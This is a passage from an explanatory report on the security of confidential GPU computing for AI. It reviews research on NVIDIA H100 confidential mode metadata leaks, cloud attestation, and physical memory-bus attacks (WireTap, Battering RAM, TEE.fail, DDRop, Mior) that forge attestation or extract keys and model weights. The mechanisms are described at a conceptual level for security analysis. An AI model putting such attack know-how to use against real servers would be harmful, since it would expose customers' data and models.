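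The encryption covers only the contents of each message. The staging buffer also holds, in plaintext, a list of the queue's page locations, markers for the next item to read and write, and a header on each item. The header includes a sequence number and the number of queue slots the message fills. Gu and colleagues found that when a command fills more than one slot, the number of slots identifies the type of command with high accuracy. They confirmed the exposure by reading these structures from the hypervisor.

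In 2025 they treated this as a leak. In the 2026 version they added that a host could change the read and write markers, which might make the GSP take commands out of order, take one twice or miss one. They wrote that this "may partially undermine" the integrity of the job. Whether it would work on a real H100 depends on how the GSP reacts. The GPU's copy engines count their messages and reject old ones, but the team did not say whether the GSP does the same for its command queue.

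### Transfer times

The GSP also moves small pieces of data in and out of the protected region for the driver. The team logged all 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one confidential VM. There were 453 reads and 3,941 writes, ranging from 8 to 4,096 bytes.

Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took roughly the same time whatever their size, because the fixed time needed to make the request exceeded the time needed to copy the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took much longer, so an observer who timed transfers could tell a large one from a small one.

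Gu and colleagues call this a potential side channel, and "potential" seems right because they took the times inside the driver and did not measure how precisely a host could time transfers from outside. They also did not show that transfer sizes reveal anything about a customer's job. Encryption doesn't hide the length of a message, so a host that can read the staging buffer may learn the size without timing anything. The remedies also have drawbacks, since constant-time handling means making the fast transfers as slow as the slow ones.

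### Fault reports

When a GPU program accesses memory that is off limits or doesn't exist, the GPU records a fault for the driver to handle. The team wrote a CUDA program that deliberately caused faults and followed the reports. Each report was encrypted and had an integrity tag when it left the protected region. Reports of faults from the GPU's computing cores used one key, and reports of faults from other parts, such as the copy engines, used another.

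The host could see one thing, the pointer the driver uses to know when a new report has arrived. NVIDIA reused an existing register to hold it, and that register is in the window that the host can read.

On the H100, the host learns only that a page fault has happened, whereas with SGX the host also learned which page the program wanted. Gu and colleagues rated the risk low because faults are rare. That rating is reasonable for programs that fault only because of an error, but programs that rely on unified memory can fault routinely, whenever the data they need is still in the CPU's memory. The number and timing of their faults might therefore reveal more about the job.

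### Unified memory

Unified memory needed the most redesign. On an ordinary GPU, the driver writes its commands into main memory and the GPU fetches them. In confidential mode, neither the driver nor the GPU can access the other's protected memory, so NVIDIA built a new two-stage procedure.

At start-up, the driver sends signed set-up commands to SEC2, the GPU's security processor. The driver doesn't encrypt them because they are standard and contain no secrets. SEC2 checks the signatures and sets up 16 work channels inside the protected region, each with a partner channel that confirms when the work is finished.

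After that, the driver encrypts each operation, such as a change to the GPU's page tables, and puts it in the staging buffer. A work channel decrypts it into the protected region and starts it on a copy engine. The completion signal is also encrypted. Gu and colleagues found no exposed queue information in this second stage, which handles the sensitive material.

The gap was in the first stage, where SEC2's own queue entries, queue pointer and completion signals were in the staging buffer unsigned and unencrypted. A host could try to direct SEC2 to commands of its choosing, but SEC2 should reject anything the driver has not signed.

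The team later judged the attack more serious, based on the same observations. In 2025 it classed the attack as denial of service, which no confidential VM promises to prevent. In 2026 it counted the readable fields as a loss of confidentiality and the possible redirection as a partial loss of integrity, and recommended encrypting the fields. The 2026 judgement is easier to defend, because a customer who was promised that the host can't interfere with a running job has little reason to care that the interference only reached the queue.

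### Wiping memory

When the driver frees memory on the GPU, it has SEC2 overwrite that memory with zeros. The driver splits large areas into chunks and signs a separate command for each, so the host can't change which memory SEC2 wipes. SEC2 signals after each chunk and again when the whole area is done.

The wipe commands are signed but not encrypted, so the host can read them. The completion signals have no protection. SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, and the list of session keys has no key for messages from SEC2 back to the driver. Gu and colleagues could not find a reason for this and asked NVIDIA to clarify.

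A host that can write to the completion signals could falsify them. The team did not report how the driver would respond to a false signal. In the mode they studied, a single VM has the whole GPU, and the GPU wipes its memory at a reset before anyone else can use it. An unfinished wipe in the middle of a session should therefore not expose one customer's data to another.

NVIDIA also changed the design of the wiping channel over time. Earlier drivers signed wipe commands with the same key as other driver commands. By the time of the study, the channel had its own signing and encryption keys, but the driver never used the encryption key. Gu and colleagues speculate that NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the wipe commands.

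### CUDA programs

The last route matters most to the hospital, because it carries the patient notes, the model weights and the programs that process them. It is also the route the team could see least of, because CUDA's runtime library and the driver component that works directly with it are closed-source and handle most operations without going through the open-source kernel driver.

The team wrote a small CUDA program that reserved GPU memory, copied data to the GPU and started a calculation. They also replaced OpenSSL, the open-source cryptography library that CUDA uses, with a version that recorded every call. This showed that CUDA collects two sets of keys from the kernel driver, one for SEC2 and one for the copy engines.

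Everything past that point is the team's reasoning about what a secure design would have to do. They identified five things that need protection:

- the customer's data and model weights
- the code of the GPU program
- the arguments passed to the program
- the launch settings, which tell the GPU how to run it
- the queues that hold the commands

The researchers expect the data and code to travel through the copy engines, encrypted with the matching keys, which agrees with NVIDIA's description. They suggest that CUDA encrypts the arguments and launch settings, and that a security engine such as SEC2 fetches and decrypts them. They also suggest that the queues either stay inside the protected region or remain encrypted outside it. All of this is plausible and fits the keys they saw, but they marked both the secrecy and the integrity of this route as unknown.

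### Watching and reordering GPU work

The exposed information is more about how the GPU is managed than about its calculations. GSP commands mostly start the GPU and allocate its resources. A host that watches the command queue can see when the VM is setting something up, tell some kinds of command apart, and notice when memory is being wiped. For the hospital, this might reveal when the model was loaded or when a job ended, but it would not reveal the contents of a patient's notes.

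Telekine, by Hunt and colleagues, presents the more worrying precedent, an attack that guessed a picture's category from the time an ordinary GPU spent on each layer of a neural network. To repeat it on a confidential H100, a host would have to see when each GPU program finishes. Those completion signals belong to the CUDA route. If CUDA encrypts them as the unified memory driver does, the host can't read them, though it might still notice when the encrypted copy in the staging buffer changes. Gu and colleagues did not test this, so their study leaves open whether the Telekine attack would work on a confidential H100.

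The evidence on reordering is thinner. On three routes, a host could alter queue pointers or completion signals, but signing or encryption would still protect the contents of the commands. An attacker might then delay or reorder genuine management commands but not write new ones. This would violate the promised integrity, but nobody has shown that it changes the result of a calculation. An attacker with a working exploit against the CPU's protections would have little use for it.

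### NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. NVIDIA does not appear to have replied in public or announced a fix for the exposed fields. Its August 2025 release notes, published a month after the study, list many limitations and known issues for confidential mode, but not the exposed queue information. As of the end of August 2026, NVIDIA's page thanking people who have reported vulnerabilities listed none of the study's eight authors for 2025 or 2026.

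This is weak evidence either way. NVIDIA may have changed the driver without saying so, or it may consider the exposures outside the product's security guarantees. In the 2026 paper, the team still described the fields as exposed and repeated its questions to NVIDIA about the registers and SEC2.

The team traces much of the trouble to the staging buffer. Because the GPU cannot reach the VM's private memory, programmers have to decide for each piece of data whether to protect it, and they can miss some. A more thorough fix that takes a different approach is in development.

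Trusted I/O, a set of new processor and device features, would remove this step. The CPU's trusted software first checks the GPU's identity and firmware and passes the evidence to the VM. If the VM accepts the GPU, the GPU may read and write the VM's private memory directly, and hardware encrypts the traffic on the PCIe link. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Queues could then sit in private memory, where the hypervisor can't read or change them, though it could probably still observe timing.

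When the team revised its paper, NVIDIA's H100 generation and the newer Blackwell still relied on staging buffers under driver version 590. Linux first supported the encrypted link and device checking in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more support planned for later versions.

### Attestation on Google Cloud

Three months before Gu and colleagues published, the Greek security company CENSUS had tested whether an H100 customer could use attestation to verify both the CPU and the GPU before sending any data. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes the tests, which ran on Google Cloud machines that paired H100s with Intel processors running TDX. Google was still offering these machines only through a private preview. CENSUS rented them, so it had no control over the hypervisor and did not try to attack anything.

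The basic checks worked. Linking them took more effort, because a valid CPU report and a valid GPU report don't by themselves prove that the two chips are working together. Intel offers a service that is meant to check both at once, but it did not work on Google Cloud at the time. CENSUS built its own link in these steps:

1. The customer sends a random number to a small server program in the confidential VM.
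2. The server creates a certificate and places a fingerprint of it, with the random number, in the CPU's attestation report.
3. The customer checks the report, and now knows that the certificate belongs to that VM.
4. The customer opens an encrypted connection using the same certificate and asks for the GPU's attestation over it.
5. NVIDIA's remote service checks the GPU, and the customer checks the service's signed answer against its own policy.
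6. The customer uploads the job over the same connection.

This is sound, but it leaves a good deal of security-critical work to the customer.

The GPU's report also doesn't cover the driver, though it includes fingerprints of the card's start-up firmware and of the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. CENSUS points out that a malicious driver could tamper with the key exchange or the encryption while the GPU's report stayed valid. The customer has to verify the driver's integrity through the CPU's side, for example by checking the VM's whole file system. In the hospital's case, someone has to make sure that the measurements in the CPU's report cover the NVIDIA driver on the VM's disk.

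Parts of the CPU's report were also hard to check. CENSUS used public source code to rebuild the Intel enclave that signs TDX reports, and got a matching fingerprint. It could not do the same for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates confidential VMs, because Intel had no equivalent procedure for it. The CPU's report contains the module's fingerprint, but customers depend on others to supply the correct value for comparison, and they could not verify cryptographically who had signed the module. Google offers a way to check the firmware that starts the VM against a signed copy, but it did not publish the firmware's source code. Customers therefore have to trust the contents of both the TDX module and the firmware.

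CENSUS notes that Intel can derive the key that certifies a machine's attestation, so Intel could in principle sign a false report that passes every check, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. Trusting Intel not to do this is a different kind of assumption from trusting the hardware, and it matters more if the verifier is a government that doesn't trust American companies. Attackers have since found other ways to forge reports without Intel's help.

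CENSUS also studied how the NVIDIA driver stores its keys. It counted 112 key slots, 44 of them in use, and its breakdown by GPU component matches that of Gu and colleagues. Both teams worked from NVIDIA's driver, so the agreement supports their reading of the code more than it confirms what happens inside the GPU.

### Why testing is still hard

Outside researchers can now buy or rent the hardware, which removes the problem that held back the designers of Graviton and HIX, but they face other obstacles.

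Because specifications are scarce, researchers spend much of their time finding out how the product works. Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor produces the GPU's attestation report. It is SEC2 according to NVIDIA's patents, but the Foundation Security Processor according to a 2023 NVIDIA presentation. Customers have to trust both processors either way, but a researcher looking for flaws would need to know which one to examine.

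Closed firmware is a bigger problem. The team could modify the kernel driver and watch what changed, but they could not do this with the GPU's firmware because secure boot rejects any firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. They don't know how SEC2 receives its firmware or how NVIDIA updates it. Researchers can only send messages to the chip and study its responses, and the chip returns zero for nearly every register and has its hardware debugging port disabled.

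Some features were also missing from the machines that researchers had:

- Gu and colleagues could not test several GPUs in one confidential VM when they first published. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, but its profiling tools don't support that mode.
- CENSUS tried to divide its H100 into partitions, which would have let it examine the isolation between customers. The GPU rejected the command, and CENSUS could not tell whether the cause was Google's configuration, the hardware or the driver.
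- Neither team could test Trusted I/O.

The software changes quickly too. CENSUS found that using driver version 565 instead of version 550, which the deployment guide specifies, crashed the VM's operating system. It advised staying on the specified version, which can delay security fixes. In August 2025 NVIDIA added support for several confidential VMs on one server, each with its own GPU, and for two Blackwell models. Results from a single H100 on an older driver don't automatically apply to newer drivers, servers with several confidential VMs, or Blackwell GPUs.

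CENSUS examined a real cloud deployment but could see only what a customer sees. Gu and colleagues could act as the host, but only on their own server, without a cloud provider's particular hypervisor, firmware and settings. A full test of the hospital's position would require a provider to let researchers attack its production system from the inside.

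## 2024 to 2026: attacks on memory encryption and forged attestation

While Gu and colleagues were examining the H100's traffic, other researchers were attacking the CPUs that a confidential GPU depends on. They exploited the same two weaknesses as in the toy cipher. Deterministic encryption turns equal values into equal ciphertexts, and a processor without freshness checks accepts old data as current. By late 2025, researchers had used these weaknesses to copy neural networks, steal the keys that sign attestation reports, and run AI software unprotected while it passed NVIDIA's checks.

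### HyperTheft: copying a neural network from its ciphertext

Inside a TEE, a neural network's page accesses and running time reveal little about its weights, because it multiplies and adds the same number of values in the same order whatever the weights are. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that the network's ciphertext reveals more, because a running network keeps writing new intermediate results to the same addresses.

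A neural network's intermediate results are decimal numbers with many digits, so two are rarely equal by chance. But some steps give the same output for many different inputs. ReLU, a common one, replaces every negative number with zero. When a network writes zero twice in a row to the same address, the ciphertext doesn't change, so a host that can read it learns that the two results were equal.

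The host can't work out each weight from this, because it sees only traces of the intermediate results and a network may have millions of weights. A few errors would also matter, since earlier research had found that one to five wrong values among about ten million can ruin a network. Yuan and colleagues therefore looked for different weights that would do the same job. Using their own data and small networks, they trained a second network to turn a record of repeated ciphertexts into weights for a simple copy of the victim network. The attacker needs to know only the kind of input, such as chest X-rays, and whether the victim network sorts its inputs into categories or predicts a number.

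The attacker has to observe one run of a network with two categories and at least ten runs of a network with ten. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Protected network | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 2 categories | ResNet | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| Handwritten digits, 2 categories | Vision Transformer | 94–98% | 91–97% |
| Small photographs, 2 categories | ResNet | 90–95% | 78–82% |
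| ImageNet photographs, 10 categories, one copy | ResNet | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| The same, with 21 copies voting | ResNet | 90–95% | 91–94% |

A stolen copy also helps with further attacks. An attacker who can query the victim model could start from the copy and match the original's accuracy with about 15% as many queries as the victim had training examples. Starting from nothing took at least 80%. The copies also revealed some information about the training data. For the X-ray networks, the team could correctly tell whether an image had been in the training set about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing and about 72% with the real weights.

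### HyperTheft and GPUs

The victims in these experiments ran on the CPU. The only GPU mentioned is a GeForce RTX 2080, which the team used to train the attacking network.

Part of the CPU evidence is simulated too. The team used a real ciphertext attack on AMD's SEV for the large Vision Transformers, with only some of each network's layers inside the TEE. The tool they wanted to use for the smaller networks did not work with the SEV-SNP firmware of the time, so they simulated it with software that recorded memory writes. The simulation matched the real tool on programs both could handle, and the attack still worked when the record kept only one in every 64 writes. This is decent evidence, though weaker than a full test on a protected machine.

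HyperTheft depends on watching memory writes, which the host cannot do on a confidential H100 because the network runs behind the firewall. The attack does threaten networks that run entirely on a CPU, and designs that keep only a large network's sensitive layers in a CPU TEE. It was tested on image classifiers and a stock-price predictor, so it is unclear how well it would work on a language model.

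Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the intermediate results before storing them, which neural networks usually tolerate. Hardware can also block the host's software from reading ciphertext, as TDX and Ciphertext Hiding on AMD's Zen 5 do. But the team warns that someone could still read the ciphertext on the wires between the processor and its memory.

### Two interposers for DDR4 memory

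In 2020, the equipment for watching those wires cost around $170,000, according to published work, so a vendor could reasonably regard it as a job for well-funded laboratories. On 30 September 2025, two university teams announced that they had done it far more cheaply on servers with DDR4 memory, an older standard that many servers still use.

In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University read memory traffic without altering it. Intel explains that they collected the ciphertext of data with few possible values and built a dictionary matching each ciphertext to its plaintext. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article on an Ethereum research forum, the equipment cost under $1,000 and the team obtained an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes. Intel's own verification software accepted the reports they forged with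 the key. The team tested the attack on four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. They used a forged report to join the test version of one, Secret Network, and received the secret from which its machines derive their keys.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). This bypasses the access checks in SGX and SEV-SNP, because the processor performs them before the interposer redirects the address. KU Leuven (2025) put the cost at under €50 and wrote that the attack leaves no trace.

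On Intel servers, the team copied ciphertext from a trusted enclave into one of their own and recovered the plaintext. On AMD servers they forged attestation, and Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains how. When a confidential VM starts, AMD's security processor computes a fingerprint of the VM's software and keeps it in encrypted memory. The team saved the encrypted fingerprint of an honest VM and put it back while a backdoored VM was starting. The security processor then signed a report for the backdoored VM as if it were the honest one.

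The AMD result matters for H100 customers because the third-generation EPYC processors that NVIDIA supports for confidential mode use DDR4. Battering RAM lets a tampered VM pass the CPU check, and that VM could then approve any GPU.

Keysight wrote on 22 October 2025 that neither attack directly applied to DDR5, the newer memory standard, or to Intel TDX. Most new confidential GPU servers use DDR5, so they would have been safe from both attacks. SecurityWeek (2025) had already reported that the Battering RAM team thought a more advanced interposer might also work on DDR5, because the underlying weakness was still present.

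### TEE.fail: reading DDR5

On 28 October, six days after Keysight's reassurance, a team that included several WireTap researchers published TEE.fail. The attack undercut that reassurance by using the same kind of eavesdropping on DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in a later summary, also called *TEE.fail*, that they built the interposer with tweezers and a soldering iron and read its signals with outdated second-hand equipment, all for under $1,000.

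The attack combined physical access with the host's ordinary powers. The interposer could watch only one of the server's many memory channels, so the team used the host's control over memory to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also used it to pause the enclave at the right moments, much as Xu and colleagues had done in 2015. An interposer is therefore much more dangerous with a malicious hypervisor than without one.

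On Intel processors, the team attacked the enclave that certifies a machine's attestation reports. SGX and TDX both depend on this enclave, and its memory is encrypted deterministically, like the rest of the machine's memory. The team recovered the machine's certification key by matching ciphertexts against a dictionary while the enclave produced a single signature. The machine had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's service rated it as fully trusted. With the key, the team could sign a report for any software on any computer, including one with no Intel processor.

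The team also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM on an AMD Zen 5 processor with Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the host's software from reading ciphertext but does not stop an interposer. The OpenSSL code was constant-time, as it had been in the CIPHERLEAKS attack four years earlier.

### A genuine GPU report from the wrong computer

Chuang and colleagues then turned to NVIDIA's confidential computing, using dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network that runs existing software inside TDX with few changes. Two applications built on dstack, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that serves as a front end to a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

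The team combined the forged CPU report with a genuine GPU report from a different computer, which they presented as their own. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news report from October 2025, explains that NVIDIA's GPUs do not tie their reports to the VM they serve. It lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as the GPUs that offer attestation.

The random number in NVIDIA's attestation procedure stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but doesn't stop them from forwarding the number to a real GPU elsewhere and returning that GPU's report. The customer can verify that a genuine, correctly configured GPU just signed the report, but not where that GPU is or whether it will run the customer's workload.

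Researchers call this a relay attack. On an honest server, the software in the confidential VM prevents it, because NVIDIA's driver negotiates keys with one particular GPU and the VM requests the report from that same GPU. The customer trusts this software because the CPU's report shows that it is unaltered. If an attacker can forge the CPU's report, the customer can no longer tell whether the GPU's report came from the GPU running the job.

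With TEE.fail, the danger is that the hospital sends its notes to a machine that it wrongly believes to be protected. The researchers did not read the H100's protected memory, get through its firewall or steal its signing key. If the notes were already in a properly attested H100, TEE.fail would give no direct way to reach them. SecurityWeek wrote that the stolen keys could be used to "compromise" NVIDIA's confidential computing, which is fair from the customer's point of view, though some headlines suggested a broader attack than the researchers claimed.

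A model's developer faces the same danger when customers run the model on their own servers. The developer might encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine with valid reports. A customer who can forge the CPU's report would receive the key and could copy the weights without attacking the GPU.

### Tying the two reports together

Six months before TEE.fail, CENSUS linked the two reports through a certificate whose fingerprint appears in the CPU's report. This link also guards against a relayed connection, in which a genuine VM passes attestation while another machine receives the data.

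The link holds only if the certificate's private key never leaves the VM and the CPU's report is genuine. Anyone else who held the key could receive the customer's data in the VM's place. TEE.fail breaks the second condition, because an attacker with a stolen certification key can put any certificate's fingerprint into a forged report.

If a GPU's attestation report identified its VM, an attacker could no longer use a report from an unrelated machine. Trusted I/O is a step toward this because it attaches the GPU to a particular VM, but the H100 and Blackwell generations did not yet use it when Gu and colleagues revised their paper.

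Even a perfect link between the GPU and the VM would only partly solve the problem, because the GPU's session keys are in the VM's memory and the CPU's report is the customer's only evidence that this memory is private. If that report is false, the attacker can read the session keys even though the H100 is genuine. Changes to the GPU's report therefore can't help much until the CPU's signing key is secure.

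Revoking stolen keys also has limited use, because a vendor can cancel a certificate only after learning that its key has leaked. The vendors were told about TEE.fail before it was published, but a thief would presumably keep the theft secret.

### DDRop: writes that never arrive

TEE.fail could read DDR5 traffic but not change it. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, which describes an interposer that drops memory writes. The team came from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, and included members of the Battering RAM group. Parts cost $159 per set in an order of ten, excluding design and assembly.

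DDR5's redesigned commands had made Battering RAM's redirection impractical. DDRop instead interferes with the error handling on the memory connection, so that the memory module discards a write without alerting the processor. The old value stays in place and still decrypts correctly. In the hospital's case, the doctor's corrected dose would never reach the memory, and the attacker would not need to save or restore anything.

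Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow down the memory, which an operator or a customer might notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that theirs runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. Once it is installed, the attacker works entirely through software.

On TDX, the attack let a VM under the team's control reach any address in the server's memory, including the records that TDX keeps about other customers' VMs. Intel's trusted software keeps the tables that decide which memory a VM may use, and it clears each new page of these tables by writing empty entries. The team dropped those writes, which left their own entries in place.

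They used this in two ways:

- **Debug mode.** They corrupted the record of a victim's VM until its debug setting switched on, which had a 50% chance of happening at each attempt. The hypervisor could then copy the VM's memory in plaintext. Afterwards the team restored the original record, so the VM kept running and its attestation status did not change.
- **A false fingerprint.** They started a VM with software of their own choosing and replaced its recorded fingerprint with that of a trustworthy VM. Intel's software then signed a valid report containing the false fingerprint.

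No signing key leaked in the second case, so there would be no key to revoke. The processor itself produced the false report.

TDX has an optional stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, that detects changes made by anyone without the right encryption key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team demonstrated the debug attack and read a victim's memory only in the default mode. The false fingerprint worked in both modes because the attacker was changing a VM encrypted under the attacker's own key. Customers who require the stronger mode get better protection for a running VM, but they can still be tricked into trusting the wrong VM.

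De Meulemeester and colleagues describe attacks on the confidential VM, not on an attached GPU. The inheritance argument still applies, because the debug attack exposed the VM memory that holds the hospital's prompts.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer did | Protections broken | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Read encrypted traffic | SGX | Under $1,000 |
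| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | Redirected addresses | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Read encrypted traffic | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Discarded writes | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 in parts |

All four fit between a processor and a removable memory module, so an attacker could not attach any of them to the H100, whose memory is sealed inside its package. NVIDIA's decision to leave that memory unencrypted has held up better than the CPU makers' decision to encrypt theirs without freshness protection.

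### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD both responded that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) acknowledged that TEE.fail affected its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, but wrote that the research did not change its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same scope limit as the reason for not planning a fix.

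The vendors have a reasonable case. They had published these exclusions years before, so they broke no written promise. Guaranteeing freshness also limited how much memory they could protect. The older SGX design detected replayed data but protected at most 512 MB, far less than a large model needs, and dropping replay detection let Intel raise the limit to 1 TB. The vendors also could not fix existing machines, since Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine.

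De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing exists to protect data from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. The threats they list are data-centre staff, contractors, tampering with memory modules during delivery, and governments that compel access. Their interposer requires only one short visit. Encrypting a server's memory seems to serve little purpose if it doesn't protect against someone who can get at that memory.

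The exclusion also assumes that the attacker has to reach the victim's server, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key doesn't. Someone can buy a server, spend as long as it takes extracting its attestation key at home, and use the key to impersonate a protected machine to customers anywhere. Guards at a large cloud provider's data centre don't prevent this unless the customer has some other way of knowing that the machine is in that data centre.

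Chuang and colleagues found that this problem was worst in blockchain projects, where anyone may join with their own hardware by presenting a valid report. These projects use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operators, but the chip makers assume that the operators are trustworthy. WireTap recommends that such networks require further permission before treating a machine as trusted.

Many projects have since begun to check where a machine is, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. Both measures make a borrowed or forged attestation report much harder to use, but they also bring back part of the trust in the operator that the TEE was supposed to replace. A hospital may accept this if the operator is a large cloud company with a reputation to lose. An inspector verifying what a government does in its own data centre gains almost nothing, because the government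 controls the building.

A secure building also doesn't protect against forgery by software. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) described an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that doesn't require anyone to install an interposer or open the server's case. It changes the routing inside the server so that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls instead of main memory. The security processor's start-up checks pass, but the table that records who owns each memory page never gets set up. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports.
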